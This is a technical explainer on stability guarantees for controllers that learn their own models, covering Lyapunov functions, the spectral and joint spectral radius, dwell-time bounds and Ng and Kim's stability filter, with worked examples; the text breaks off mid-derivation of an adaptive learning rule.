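# Lyapunov, spectral-radius and contraction guarantees for controllers that learn their own models

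## What does it mean for a learning controller to be stable?

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering concerned with controllers that adjust themselves while they run. An ordinary controller, such as a ship's autopilot, measures what a machine is doing and responds by a fixed rule, while an adaptive controller also revises the rule. Engineers began building adaptive controllers in the 1950s, largely for aircraft, whose response to the same command varies with speed, altitude and remaining fuel. Much of this work is now called learning-based control, and the part of the controller that changes may be a neural network.

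A controller can make a machine unstable, and in the worst case an unstable system fails, burns out or disintegrates, according to lecture notes from the University of South Australia. Stability theory gives conditions that rule this out. For a fixed system with known equations, the basic ones date from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 thesis. They are harder to use with a learning controller because engineers calculate them from a model of the machine, and the controller keeps replacing that model with another that is also slightly wrong.

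### Plant, model and controller

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state, x, is the list of numbers that fixes its future behaviour once the future inputs are known: for a cart on a track, position and velocity. At each time step k the controller reads the state and computes an input u, and the plant moves to

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), with u(k) = π(x(k)).

Here f is the plant's true dynamics, π is the controller (also called the policy) and w is a disturbance, such as wind. The plant and controller together form the closed loop. Stability is a property of that loop, so a controller can stabilize an unstable plant or make a stable one diverge.

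Engineers never know f exactly, so they use a model. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write this model as the sum of a nominal part from physics and a part fitted to data. If the plant is linear, x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k), the usual method is least squares, which finds the matrices Â and B̂ that minimize the sum of squared one-step prediction errors over the recorded data. Their tutorial concentrates on offline learning, where the fitting ends before the controller starts running. Online learning, where the model or controller changes using data gathered during operation, is harder.

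Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, describe the online case as two loops. The inner loop is ordinary feedback from measurement to input, and the outer loop adjusts the controller's parameters. In a self-tuning regulator, the standard design of this kind, the outer loop re-estimates the model with each new measurement, recomputes the control law from the new estimate, and applies it. Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, analysed a version that combines a least-squares estimator with a regulator designed to minimise the variance of the output.

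The redesign step in that regulator uses certainty equivalence, which means it designs the controller as if the current estimate were the true plant, ignoring any uncertainty in the estimate. The main alternative, dual control, takes that uncertainty into account. A dual controller deliberately perturbs the plant to learn more about it, and has to maintain a probability distribution over the unknown states and parameters. Bernhardsson and Åström find the idea very interesting but "unfortunately very complicated", which largely explains why certainty equivalence is the common choice.

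### What "stable" can mean

Engineers use "stable" for several properties of different strength. In the table, the target is x = 0, which loses no generality because one can always measure the state relative to the target. The symbol γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero, and β is a function that increases with its first argument and decays to zero as k grows.

| Property | In words | Formula |
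|---|---|---|
| Stable | A state that starts near the target stays near it. | ‖x(k)‖ ≤ γ(‖x(0)‖) |
| Asymptotically stable | A state that starts near the target stays near it and converges to it. | ‖x(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, k) |
| Exponentially stable | The distance to the target shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence. | ‖x(k)‖ ≤ c rᵏ ‖x(0)‖, with c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ r < 1 |
| Bounded-input bounded-output stable | Every bounded input produces a bounded output. | sup ‖y‖ is finite whenever sup ‖u‖ is finite |
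| Input-to-state stable | The state stays within a fading effect of the start plus an allowance set by the largest disturbance. | ‖x(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, k) + γ(sup ‖w‖) |
| Ultimately bounded | After some time the state is within a fixed distance of the target and remains there. | ‖x(k)‖ ≤ b for all k ≥ T |

The first three properties describe a loop that nothing disturbs. For a linear system that hardly matters, because convergence without disturbances already implies a bounded response to bounded ones. A scalar loop x(k+1) = a x(k) + w(k) with |a| < 1 and |w(k)| ≤ W satisfies

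|x(k)| ≤ |a|ᵏ |x(0)| + W/(1 − |a|),

so the start fades away and a residue proportional to W remains.

A nonlinear system can be asymptotically stable without input and still diverge under a bounded input. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, gives the continuous-time example dx/dt = −arctan(x) + u. With u = 0, the system is asymptotically stable and every trajectory goes to zero. But the restoring term never exceeds π/2, about 1.57, in magnitude, so a constant input of u = 2 makes x increase at a rate of at least 0.43 forever, and x goes to infinity. Dashkovskiy (2025), in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, concludes that small inputs lead to small states, and inputs that die out lead to states that die out, for linear systems and input-to-state stable ones, but not for others.

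This matters for learning because Schoellig and colleagues, like many others in the field, include the model's error in w along with the wind. A controller built on an imperfect model then faces a disturbance that may never vanish, so ultimate boundedness is often the realistic goal. Yang and Sun note that neural-network controllers typically come with exactly this guarantee, because the network never reproduces the unknown function perfectly. For a linear plant, however, the model's contribution to w is (A − Â)x + (B − B̂)u, which is bounded only while x and u are. A proof that assumes a bounded state in order to establish one is therefore circular, unless the controller actively enforces limits on the state or the model error is small enough to be harmless.

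### Lyapunov's direct method

Checking these definitions directly would require following every trajectory for all time. Lyapunov's direct method replaces that with a check at each point of the state space. The idea comes from mechanics. A pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still, and we can know this without solving for its motion. Lyapunov saw that any function V(x) can replace energy if it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along the motion.

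In discrete time the method asks for upper and lower bounds on V in terms of the distance ‖x‖, and for a condition on its change over one step. If V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ 0 throughout a neighbourhood of the target, the target is stable. If the change is at most −α(‖x(k)‖), where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero and grows without limit, it is asymptotically stable. In continuous time the derivative takes the place of the difference. For a system dx/dt = f(x),

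dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x),

and the target is stable if this is never positive near it, and asymptotically stable if it is strictly negative everywhere near it except at the target itself. Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, explains the method through the level sets of V, the closed surfaces on which V is constant. A trajectory along which V falls can cross such a surface inwards and never outwards.

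A stronger condition also gives a speed. Suppose V is comparable to squared distance, m₁‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ m₂‖x‖², and shrinks by at least a fixed factor r < 1 at each step:

V(x(k+1)) ≤ r V(x(k)).

Applying this k times gives V(x(k)) ≤ rᵏ V(x(0)), and the two bounds on V turn it into exponential stability:

‖x(k)‖ ≤ √(m₂/m₁) · r^(k/2) · ‖x(0)‖.

The factor r is the decay rate of V. In continuous time, the condition becomes dV/dt ≤ −μV, which gives the same bound with e^(−μt/2) in place of r^(k/2).

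A disturbance adds one term, d, to the decrease condition. If V(x(k+1)) ≤ r V(x(k)) + d, then V(x(k)) ≤ rᵏ V(x(0)) + d/(1 − r), so V is ultimately bounded by d/(1 − r). Gaussian noise has no largest value, so no constant d covers every disturbance, and the condition must hold in expectation instead. Schoellig and colleagues state a theorem in which V falls on average by at least ℓ(x) − c at each step, where ℓ(x) is a cost and the constant c measures the noise. The long-run average of ℓ is then at most c.

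All of this holds only where the Lyapunov function V decreases. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop returns to its target, and it can be much smaller than the state space. For example, the state of the plant x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k) grows by 20 per cent a step without control. Suppose the controller computes u = −x, but the actuator can only deliver inputs between −1 and 1. When |x| ≤ 1, the actuator delivers the full input and the state shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. When |x| is between 1 and 5, the actuator is at its limit and the next state has size 1.2|x| − 1, which is still less than |x|. A state at 5 stays there. A state at 5.1 moves to 5.12 and keeps growing, and no other controller could prevent this with the same actuator. V = x² therefore decreases only strictly between −5 and 5, and that interval is the region of attraction.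 In higher dimensions one seldom finds the exact region. The usual substitute is the largest set of the form V(x) ≤ c on which V decreases, since a trajectory that starts there cannot leave.

A certificate is a function V together with the set on which someone has verified these conditions. Failing to find one does not prove that the system is unstable, because the method gives no general way to construct V, and a particular guess can fail even when the system is stable.

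### Linear systems and the spectral radius

Linear systems are the exception: there a recipe exists. For a fixed closed loop x(k+1) = A x(k), try V(x) = xᵀPx with P a symmetric positive definite matrix, meaning that V is positive for every nonzero x. The change in V over a step is xᵀ(AᵀPA − P)x, so V decreases if P solves the Lyapunov equation

AᵀPA − P = −Q

for some positive definite Q. The engineer picks Q, often the identity matrix, and solves for P, which is a set of ordinary linear equations.

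For a positive definite Q, the equation AᵀPA − P = −Q has a positive definite solution P exactly when the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below one. To see that this condition is necessary, let v be an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ. Multiplying the equation by the conjugate transpose v\* on the left and by v on the right gives (|λ|² − 1) v\*Pv = −v\*Qv. Both v\*Pv and v\*Qv are positive, so |λ| < 1. Conversely, if every eigenvalue is smaller than one in absolute value, the powers of A converge to zero and the sum Q + AᵀQA + (A²)ᵀQA² + … converges to the required P. In continuous time, the equation becomes AᵀP + PA = −Q, and every eigenvalue must have a negative real part.

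The two tests agree on whether a fixed linear loop is stable, but P carries more information. The matrix A with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has spectral radius 0.5, which suggests that the state halves at every step. But from (0, 1) the next state is (2, 0.5), about twice as far from the target. With Q equal to the identity, the Lyapunov equation gives a V that falls from 13.2 to 12.2 over that step. V falls during this temporary outward swing because it weights the second coordinate heavily. The equation guarantees only that V is multiplied by at most about 0.93 per step, although in the long run V shrinks by a factor of about four per step. Lyapunov certificates often prove convergence but underestimate its speed in this way.

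### A certificate for the model

Return to the plant x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k), without the actuator limit, and suppose that the controller does not know the number 1.2. It has an estimate â, and so its model is x(k+1) = â x(k) + u(k). Certainty equivalence leads it to apply u = −â x, which cancels the model's motion entirely. On the model, the closed-loop factor is

â − â = 0,

whatever â is. The spectral radius is zero. The Lyapunov equation has the solution P = Q. By every test above, the loop is as stable as a loop can be, with a decay rate of zero and the target reached in one step.

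On the real plant the factor is 1.2 − â, so the loop is stable only if |1.2 − â| < 1, that is, for â between 0.2 and 2.2.

| Estimate â | Factor on the model | Factor on the plant | What the plant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | grows by 10% a step |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | converges slowly |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | reaches the target in one step |
| 2.0 | 0 | −0.8 | converges, changing sign each step |
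| 2.3 | 0 | −1.1 | grows, changing sign each step |

The calculation on the model is correct, but the plant is a different system. Even when â is inside the stable interval, the bound computed from the model can be too small. With disturbances of size up to W, the model implies that the state never exceeds W after the first step. At â = 0.3 the plant is stable, but the corresponding bound is W/(1 − 0.9), ten times as large. The central problem with certifying a learning controller is that a certificate computed on the model applies only to the model, and extending it to the plant requires a separate argument.

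One might hope that learning supplies that argument, since data pull â towards 1.2. Without noise they do so at once, because a single measurement at any nonzero state reveals the coefficient. With noise, the least-squares estimate misses by

â − 1.2 = Σ w(i)x(i) / Σ x(i)²,

and the denominator is small precisely when the controller has been doing its job and holding the state near zero. A first measurement at x = 0.1 with a disturbance of −0.11 gives â = 0.1, which destabilises the plant. The state then grows, the data become more informative, and the estimate improves. So the learner may well recover, but only after the excursion that the certificate was supposed to exclude.

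A close fit to the data does not guarantee stability either. Bernhardsson and Åström show that a learner cannot separate the plant's own dynamics from the effect of the input if the input has always been a fixed multiple of the state. Suppose the plant above has been running under u = −0.7x, which halves its state at each step, and the learner must now estimate the coefficients on x and u. Their true values are 1.2 and 1, but 0.57 and 0.1 also fit every noiseless measurement, since 0.57 − 0.1 × 0.7 equals 0.5 too. A certainty-equivalent redesign based on the second pair raises the gain from 0.7 to 5.7. This gives the model a factor of 0 again, but it gives the plant a factor of −4.5. Signals varied enough to distinguish the two pairs, a condition called persistent excitation, would have prevented this, but a controller that is working smoothly does not produce them by itself.

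The mismatch can also be harmless. In another of their examples, the plant is y(t+1) = 0.9 y(t) + 3 u(t), plus noise that is correlated from one step to the next, and the self-tuner's model wrongly fixes the coefficient on u at 1. The controller that minimizes output variance for this plant is u = −0.2 y. The self-tuner ends up with this controller if its estimates converge and its signals stay bounded in mean square, and the real loop then has a factor of 0.3. Its model has a coefficient of 0.2 on y, where the plant has 0.9. Had the learner found the true 0.9 and kept its wrong assumption about u, the factor would have been 0.9 − 2.7 = −1.8, which is unstable. Stability therefore depends on the loop that the whole model leads the controller to build, and accuracy in one parameter is a poor guide to it.

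### What kind of claim a guarantee is

That last result holds if the estimates converge and the signals stay bounded. Åström and Wittenmark's two theorems of 1973 also describe the closed loop on the assumption that the estimates converge, but they don't establish that this happens. Every guarantee for a learning controller has such conditions on the plant, the noise and the learner, and most disputes about what a guarantee is worth are about these conditions.

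The scalar plant, with unknown coefficient a, shows how the claim changes with the conditions. A nominal guarantee is that the loop is stable if a = â exactly. This is of little use by itself, since a never equals â. A robust guarantee is that if |a − â| ≤ ε for some ε below one, and |w| ≤ W, then |x(k)| ≤ εᵏ|x(0)| + W/(1 − ε). It covers every plant in a range, but someone must justify the range. A probabilistic guarantee derives the range from data. If the plant is linear and the noise has the assumed distribution, then |a − â| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and the bound on the state holds with that probability too.

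A probabilistic guarantee includes a chance of failure, δ, which accounts for bad luck with the noise but not for choosing the wrong kind of model. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a car that learns the height of wavy terrain from measurements with a gap in the middle. A Bayesian regression built from the right periodic functions predicts well across the gap. With the wrong functions, it can produce biased predictions with narrow error bars. Their overview of method families lists the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error without fitting a model, as "none intrinsic".

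When the controller learns online, the estimate â becomes part of the closed loop, whose state is now (x, â). The input −â x multiplies two state variables, so the loop is nonlinear even though the plant is linear. Stability then requires a condition that the offline case does not have. For the scalar plant this condition is mild. If the learner keeps |a − â(k)| ≤ ε < 1 at every step, the robust bound above holds for any sequence of updates, because without disturbances each step multiplies |x| by at most ε. This reasoning fails with two or more plant states, where a sequence of controllers can drive the plant state to infinity even if each one would stabilise the plant if left in place.

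## Why is a spectral radius below one at every step not enough?

A linear controller computes its input as u(k) = K(k) x(k), and engineers call the matrix K(k) the gain. On a linear plant, leaving disturbances aside for the moment, the state then moves by

x(k+1) = D(k) x(k), with D(k) = A + B K(k).

If the gain never changes, a spectral radius below one is enough to bring the state to zero. A learning controller keeps revising K, so D changes too, and the state after k steps is

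x(k) = D(k−1) ⋯ D(1) D(0) x(0).

A disturbance reaches later states through the product of all the matrices that come after it. Stability therefore depends on these products. For a scalar plant, the spectral radius of a product equals the product of the spectral radii, but for matrices it can be far larger.

### Two stable loops that diverge together

Ng and Kim (2004), in *Stable adaptive control with online learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose a learner switches between two gains, which produce the closed-loop matrices

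S = [0.9 0; 10 0.9] and T = [0.9 10; 0 0.9],

with a semicolon between the rows. Both are triangular with 0.9 on the diagonal, so both have spectral radius 0.9, and either one would bring the state to zero if the learner left it in place. If the learner alternates between them, two steps multiply the state by

TS = [100.81 9; 9 0.81],

whose spectral radius is about 101.6. After 100 steps the state is around 10¹⁰⁰.

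Starting from (1, 0), S adds ten times the first coordinate to the second, which gives (0.9, 10). If S were applied at every step, the first coordinate would decay toward zero, and the second would eventually do the same. But if T is applied next, it adds ten times the second coordinate to the first, which gives (100.81, 9). Alternating the two matrices makes the state grow because each coordinate then feeds the other, which doesn't happen under either matrix alone.

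The underlying cause is the temporary outward swing of a stable matrix, called transient growth. The powers of S are

Sᵏ = [0.9ᵏ 0; 10k·0.9ᵏ⁻¹ 0.9ᵏ],

and the factor k in the corner entry outruns the decay for a while. The right measure of this is the largest singular value, σmax, which is the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector. It also tells us how long the learner must hold each gain. T is the transpose of S, so holding S for k steps and then T for k steps gives a product with spectral radius exactly σmax(Sᵏ)².

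| Steps k on each gain | σmax(Sᵏ) | Long-run factor per round of 2k steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 101.6 |
| 9 | 38.7 | 1,501 |
| 30 | 14.1 | 200 |
| 62 | 1.003 | 1.005 |
| 63 | 0.917 | 0.841 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.0009 |

The alternation barely diverges with 62 steps on each gain and converges with 63. Holding each gain for slightly longer than one step makes each round worse, because the transient grows until it peaks at 9 steps. The spectral radius of 0.9 is not enough to determine that 63 steps are needed.

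Conversely, a system can be stable even when its spectral radius is above one at every step. The diagonal matrices with entries (2, 0.1) and (0.1, 2) are both unstable, but alternating them multiplies both coordinates by 0.2 every two steps. In *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, Shorten, Wirth and colleagues treat stabilising a family of unstable systems by switching between them as a separate research problem.

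### The joint spectral radius and common Lyapunov functions

A learner's next gain depends on data that nobody has seen yet, so a cautious engineer might ask for stability under every possible order of updates. The joint spectral radius answers that question. It is the fastest long-run growth rate over all products of matrices drawn from a set M:

ρ(M) = lim (t → ∞) max ‖Aₜ ⋯ A₁‖^(1/t), with every Aᵢ in M.

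Gian-Carlo Rota and Gilbert Strang introduced the joint spectral radius, ρ(M), in 1960. *Data-driven stability analysis of switched affine systems* (2021) restates the basic theorem that, for a finite set of matrices M, the system converges under arbitrary switching exactly when ρ(M) < 1. The joint spectral radius can also certify learning rules. *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (2026) applies it to Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the long-run value of each action, by treating the updates as a switched linear system.

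Products of any finite length t bound the joint spectral radius ρ on both sides. The largest spectral radius among them, raised to the power 1/t, is a lower bound, and the largest norm raised to the same power is an upper bound. For S and T, the product TS gives a lower bound of √101.6, or about 10.08, and the norm of the single matrices gives an upper bound of the same value. The two bounds are equal, so ρ is about 10.08.

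Proving that a set is stable tends to be slower. Even for S alone, the norms of the powers do not fall below one until k = 63, and with two matrices there are 2⁶³ products of that length, about nine billion billion. A common Lyapunov function avoids the enumeration. This is a single V that decreases under every matrix in the set,

V(Ax) ≤ r V(x) for all x and all A in M, with r < 1.

A common Lyapunov function V falls at every step, whichever matrix the learner uses. The scalar plant had one, V = x², which works for every estimate within ε of the truth.

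If the joint spectral radius ρ(M) is below 1, a common Lyapunov function V always exists, because ρ(M) equals the smallest one-step growth factor that a choice of norm can give. *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control* (Vuille, Berger and Jungers, 2026) starts from this result. The difficulty is finding the norm. If V has the quadratic form xᵀPx, semidefinite programming, a standard type of convex optimization, finds the best P efficiently, but the search can fail even when the set is stable. *Data-driven stability analysis of switched linear systems with Sum of Squares guarantees* (2021) notes that some stable switched systems have no common quadratic Lyapunov function, and uses higher-degree polynomials for that reason.

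S and T each have a quadratic Lyapunov function. Under S, V_S = (350x₁)² + x₂² falls to at most 0.836 times its previous value at each step, and V_T = x₁² + (350x₂)² does the same under T. No function, quadratic or otherwise, can be a Lyapunov function for both, because their joint spectral radius is above one.

If a finite set of matrices has a joint spectral radius below one, the system is exponentially stable under arbitrary switching among them. Shorten and colleagues point out that this stability extends to all weighted averages of the matrices. D depends on K through A + BK, so averaging two gains averages their closed-loop matrices. An engineer who certifies a few corner gains together has therefore certified every gain between them, and the learner can move through that region at any speed. The certificate requires the true plant to be exponentially stable under arbitrary switching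 among all the corner gains.

### What undecidability rules out

Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) proved in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable* that no algorithm can always determine whether the joint spectral radius of a finite set of matrices with rational entries is at most one, even when the set contains only two matrices.

Blondel and Tsitsiklis start their proof from probabilistic finite automata, machines that move at random between finitely many states with probabilities that depend on the symbol they read. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether some input makes it end in an accepting state with probability above a given threshold. From any such machine, they construct a set of matrices whose joint spectral radius exceeds one exactly when such an input exists. An algorithm that could always tell whether the joint spectral radius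 exceeds one would therefore solve the automaton problem too, so no such algorithm exists. They then reduce the set to two matrices by combining all its members into one large block matrix and adding a second matrix that permutes the blocks.

The problem persists even with simple switching rules. Blondel and Tsitsiklis show that when the sign of one linear combination of the state selects between two matrices, it is undecidable whether trajectories stay bounded.

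The undecidability result concerns an algorithm that must be right for every set of matrices, including those with a joint spectral radius ρ of exactly one. The upper and lower bounds eventually settle every other case. If ρ is 0.98, some upper bound falls below one, and if it is 1.02, some product has a spectral radius above one. Engineers would not want an aircraft whose worst-case growth rate is exactly one, so being unable to decide that case matters little in practice. Running time is a more serious obstacle. Blondel and Tsitsiklis cite an earlier result that no algorithm can approximate ρ in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their own proof leaves open whether ρ < 1 is decidable.

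### Computing the bound, with and without a model

When the matrices are known, the polytope algorithm is a common method for computing ρ. It starts with a guess at which product grows fastest and rescales the matrices so that this product neither grows nor shrinks. It then applies the matrices repeatedly to the product's leading eigenvector and builds a polytope from the resulting points. If no matrix moves a corner outside the polytope, the polytope defines a norm in which no rescaled matrix lengthens any vector, and the guessed product gives ρ exactly. *Nonlinear Joint Spectral Radius* (2025) extends the method to a class of nonlinear maps. *Notes on Simplifying the Construction of Barabanov Norms* (2025) cites tools including a Matlab toolbox, an improved polytope algorithm from 2020 and a hybrid method from 2025.

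Other methods don't need a known model. *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems* (Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues, 2018) showed that a finite number of observations can support a stability guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. In later versions, the experimenter starts the system from random directions, records where it is one step later, and finds the quadratic function that shrinks fastest on the recorded pairs. A statistical argument then bounds the share of untested directions in which the function might grow, and the bound on ρ is increased to allow for them. This increase becomes very large when P weights some directions much more than others. *A Stochastic-Optimization-Based Adaptive-Sampling Scheme* (Vuille, Berger and Jungers, 2025) reduces the increase by learning which directions to sample, and its method needed less data on test systems with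 up to five states.

The 2026 study by the same three researchers compares this direct approach with an indirect one, which estimates the matrices first and then certifies the estimate. Their indirect bound has the form

ρ(plant) ≤ [ρ_quad(model) + (ε + W)√κ] / ζ.

Here ρ_quad is the best one-step factor that a quadratic function achieves on the model, ε is a tolerance for prediction error, W is a cutoff for the size of the noise, and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P. The divisor ζ is below one and approaches one as prediction errors larger than ε become rarer. The formula is one answer to the problem that a certificate applies only to the model, since it gives the amount by which the guarantee weakens on the plant.

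Vuille and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulated network with five states that switches between three layouts. With small Gaussian noise, the indirect approach certified stability at 95 per cent confidence from about 800 samples, and the direct approach needed about 2,200. When roughly one measurement in 250 was a gross outlier, only the indirect approach gave a useful bound, because it can discard bad records in its identification step. The direct approach requires its function to shrink on every recorded step, so a few bad records can prevent it from giving a useful bound.

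These results do not apply directly to a controller that learns, because they require a fixed set of matrices, each with some minimum probability of appearing in the data. Every new gain the learner proposes creates a matrix that was never in the sample.

### Waiting between updates

Stability under every order of updates is often too strict a requirement, as S and T show. An engineer can instead limit how often the gain changes by setting a minimum time between changes, called the dwell time. Lyapunov functions give a simple bound on the dwell time.

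Suppose that each gain has its own Lyapunov function, that each step multiplies the current function by at most r < 1, and that no function is ever more than μ times another at the same state. Right after an update, the new function may be μ times as large as the old one. After τ steps with one gain and a switch to the next,

V_new ≤ μ rᵗ V_old, with t = τ,

and this is smaller than V_old if μ r^τ < 1. Taking logarithms, updates must be more than

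τ > ln μ / ln(1/r)

steps apart. For S and T, μ is 350² = 122,500 and r is 0.836, which gives 65.5, so 66 steps suffice. The exact answer was 63. A poorer choice of Lyapunov functions gives a poorer bound: with a weight of 100 in place of 350, it rises to 93 steps.

The formula also covers learners that make small updates at every step. A small change in the gain changes the Lyapunov function only a little, so μ is close to one. With r = 0.9, the gain may change at every step as long as μ stays below 1.11. A learner can therefore protect stability by making its updates either rare or small.

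A fixed dwell time is too restrictive when new data require several switches in quick succession. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, require only that the number of switches in any interval of length T is at most N₀ + T/τ, where N₀ allows for occasional bursts. Each switch can multiply V by up to μ, so after k steps V is at most μ^(N₀ + k/τ) rᵏ times its initial value. This bound goes to zero under the same condition on τ as before, because a burst adds only the constant factor μ^N₀. But with μ = 122,500, a burst of three switches could multiply V by about 1.8 × 10¹⁵, which would be unacceptable in practice.

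The two kinds of dwell time are not interchangeable, although this derivation makes them look that way. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives a counterexample in which a bound that guarantees stability for a fixed dwell time does not guarantee it for an average dwell time. Better Lyapunov functions can also tighten the average bound. *Minimum Average Dwell-Time Computations via Continuous Piecewise Quadratic Lyapunov Functions* (Andersen and Hafstein, 2026) divides the state space into cones, uses a different quadratic on each, and finds all the quadratics together by linear programming.

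Hespanha and Morse apply their theorem to an adaptive controller with a finite list of candidate models, each with its own controller. A supervisor keeps a running score of each model's prediction errors, with older errors counting for less. It changes controllers only when the current model's score is worse than the best score by a factor of at least 1 + h. This margin, called hysteresis, makes switching slow on average. If it is large enough relative to how fast the supervisor discounts old errors, all signals stay bounded under bounded noise, even if switching never stops. For simplicity, their proof assumes that one model on the list matches the plant exactly.

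A supervisor can also use dwell time to gather evidence. Sun and Jadbabaie (2026), in *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control*, consider N candidate controllers, some of which destabilise the plant. Their supervisor runs one controller for a fixed number of steps, estimates the state at the start of that episode from the first few outputs, and uses the estimate to predict the last output. A large prediction error suggests that the controller is destabilising, and a destabilising controller produces such an error with probability at least 2/5 per episode. The closer an unstable loop's spectral radius is to one, the longer each episode must be, because slow divergence is hard to tell from noise. The supervisor finds the right controller in a number of steps that grows like N log²N, but it runs destabilising controllers for whole episodes in the process, and the true plant must again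 be on the list.

### A filter for any learner

Dwell-time rules limit how often the learner can change the gain, but they don't check the gains it proposes. Ng and Kim's filter checks each gain proposed by an arbitrary learning algorithm before it reaches the plant. The filter has two settings, a window length N and a margin ε. It needs a starting gain whose closed-loop matrix D(0) satisfies σmax(D(0)^N) ≤ 1 − ε. Any stable matrix meets this condition if N is large enough. At each step t, the filter works as follows.

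1. The learner proposes a gain K̂, and the filter computes D̂ = A + BK̂.
2. The filter computes σmax for N products of N matrices each. The first is D̂ D(t−1) ⋯ D(t−N+1). The next contains two copies of D̂ and drops the oldest matrix, and so on up to D̂^N.
3. If all N values are at most 1 − ε, the filter accepts K̂. Otherwise it keeps the previous gain.

The repeated copies of D̂ matter because the filter might reject everything the learner proposes afterwards, so K̂ must be safe to keep for any length of time. Passing all N tests guarantees that every window of N consecutive steps shrinks the state by at least the factor 1 − ε, so the effect of any old disturbance decays geometrically. From this, Ng and Kim prove that the closed loop is bounded-input bounded-output stable whatever the learner does, as long as its gains are bounded.

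The bound is too large to be useful in practice. The proof limits the state to N(1 + ψ)^N/ε times the largest disturbance, where ψ is a bound on the size of the closed-loop matrices. For S and T with N = 150 and ε = 0.1, that factor is more than 10¹⁵⁹. The theorem therefore rules out divergence but doesn't guarantee that the state stays small.

Ng and Kim ran the filter with those settings on a learner that alternately proposes S and T. The filter rejected most of the proposals and allowed a switch only about every 140 steps. That is more than twice the 63 steps that the pair needs, because the filter requires a net decrease over every window, including windows with two switches. With the same margin and N below 126, the filter would never allow a switch between these two gains.

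In their plot, the first coordinate of the state stays between −2 and 4 for 100 steps, but the second can vary much more. While S is in place, disturbances with a standard deviation of one eventually give the second coordinate a standard deviation of about 160. S itself causes this spread, and the filter allows it.

Ng and Kim's other experiment simulates a Boeing 747 in cruise flight. The state is the sideslip angle, bank angle, yaw rate and roll rate, and the controller moves the rudder and ailerons. It receives noisy measurements of only the bank angle and roll rate, and the two sensors occasionally swap reliability levels. The learner tracks the variance of each sensor's noise and uses it to recompute the gain and the state estimator. To apply the filter, they combine the true state and its estimate into one eight-dimensional state.

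Because of a subtle bug in the learner, each update had a small chance of pushing a variance below zero. When that happened, the design software set the estimator to ignore all later measurements, and without the filter the simulated aircraft went into growing oscillations. The filter kept the aircraft flying by holding the last gains that had passed.

This is a good reason to check a learner's output independently of its code, but it is a weaker test of the filter than the experiment with S and T. The faulty gains stayed constant, so the diverging loop must have had a spectral radius of at least one. A plain eigenvalue check would therefore have caught them, and only the alternating gains needed the tests on products.

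### The filter needs to know the plant

The filter needs A and B to compute D̂. In the 747 simulation, Ng and Kim took both from a standard model, and the learner estimated only the noise. A controller that also learns A and B can run the filter on its estimates, but the products are then those of the learned model, not the real system, and revising the estimates changes every matrix in the window.

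The true system can remain stable if the model errors are small enough. Suppose that every product of j consecutive model matrices has norm at most Cρʲ, and that each true matrix is within ε of its model. A lemma in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the true products decay at rate ρ + Cε or faster. The constant C measures transient growth, and when it is large, the lemma allows only very small errors. If S is used at every step with ρ = 0.95, C is about 76, so the lemma guarantees decay only for errors below about 0.0007. An error of 0.001 in the upper right entry of S is enough to raise its spectral radius to one.

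If the engineer knows only that the plant is one of k possibilities, Ng and Kim propose testing every sequence of those possibilities over the N-step window. This also covers plants that change within the set while the controller runs, but it requires k^N matrix products, or about 10⁴⁵ for two possibilities and N = 150. They suggest changing the coordinates of the state so that a much shorter window suffices, in some cases N = 1. At N = 1, the filter tests whether every possible closed-loop matrix shrinks the same weighted distance at every step, which is the condition for a common quadratic Lyapunov function.

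## How does a Lyapunov function produce a learning rule?

Ng and Kim's filter checks a learner that somebody else designed, and it requires a known plant. An older method from adaptive control derives the learning rule from a Lyapunov function instead. The engineer writes one Lyapunov function for the plant and the learner together, differentiates it, and picks the update rule that keeps the function from increasing. The unknown plant parameters appear in the function but not in the rule, so the controller does not need their values.

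### One unknown number

The method is simplest in continuous time. Take the plant dx/dt = a x + u, where a is an unknown constant, and let the controller apply u = −k x with an adjustable gain k. The closed loop is dx/dt = (a − k) x, which is stable for any fixed k above a. The learning rule is

dk/dt = γ x²,

where the constant γ > 0 is the learning rate. The gain rises for as long as the state is away from zero.

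To see where this rule comes from, start with ½x² as the energy. Its derivative is (a − k) x², which is positive while k is too small. Let k\* be any gain above a. Then

d(½x²)/dt = −(k\* − a) x² − (k − k\*) x².

The first term is the decay that the fixed gain k\* would give. The second depends on the unknown error k − k\*, and it can have either sign. So add a term for that error to the energy:

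V = ½x² + (k − k\*)² / (2γ).

Since k\* is constant, the new term has derivative (k − k\*)(dk/dt)/γ, and the total is

dV/dt = −(k\* − a) x² + (k − k\*) [(1/γ) dk/dt − x²].

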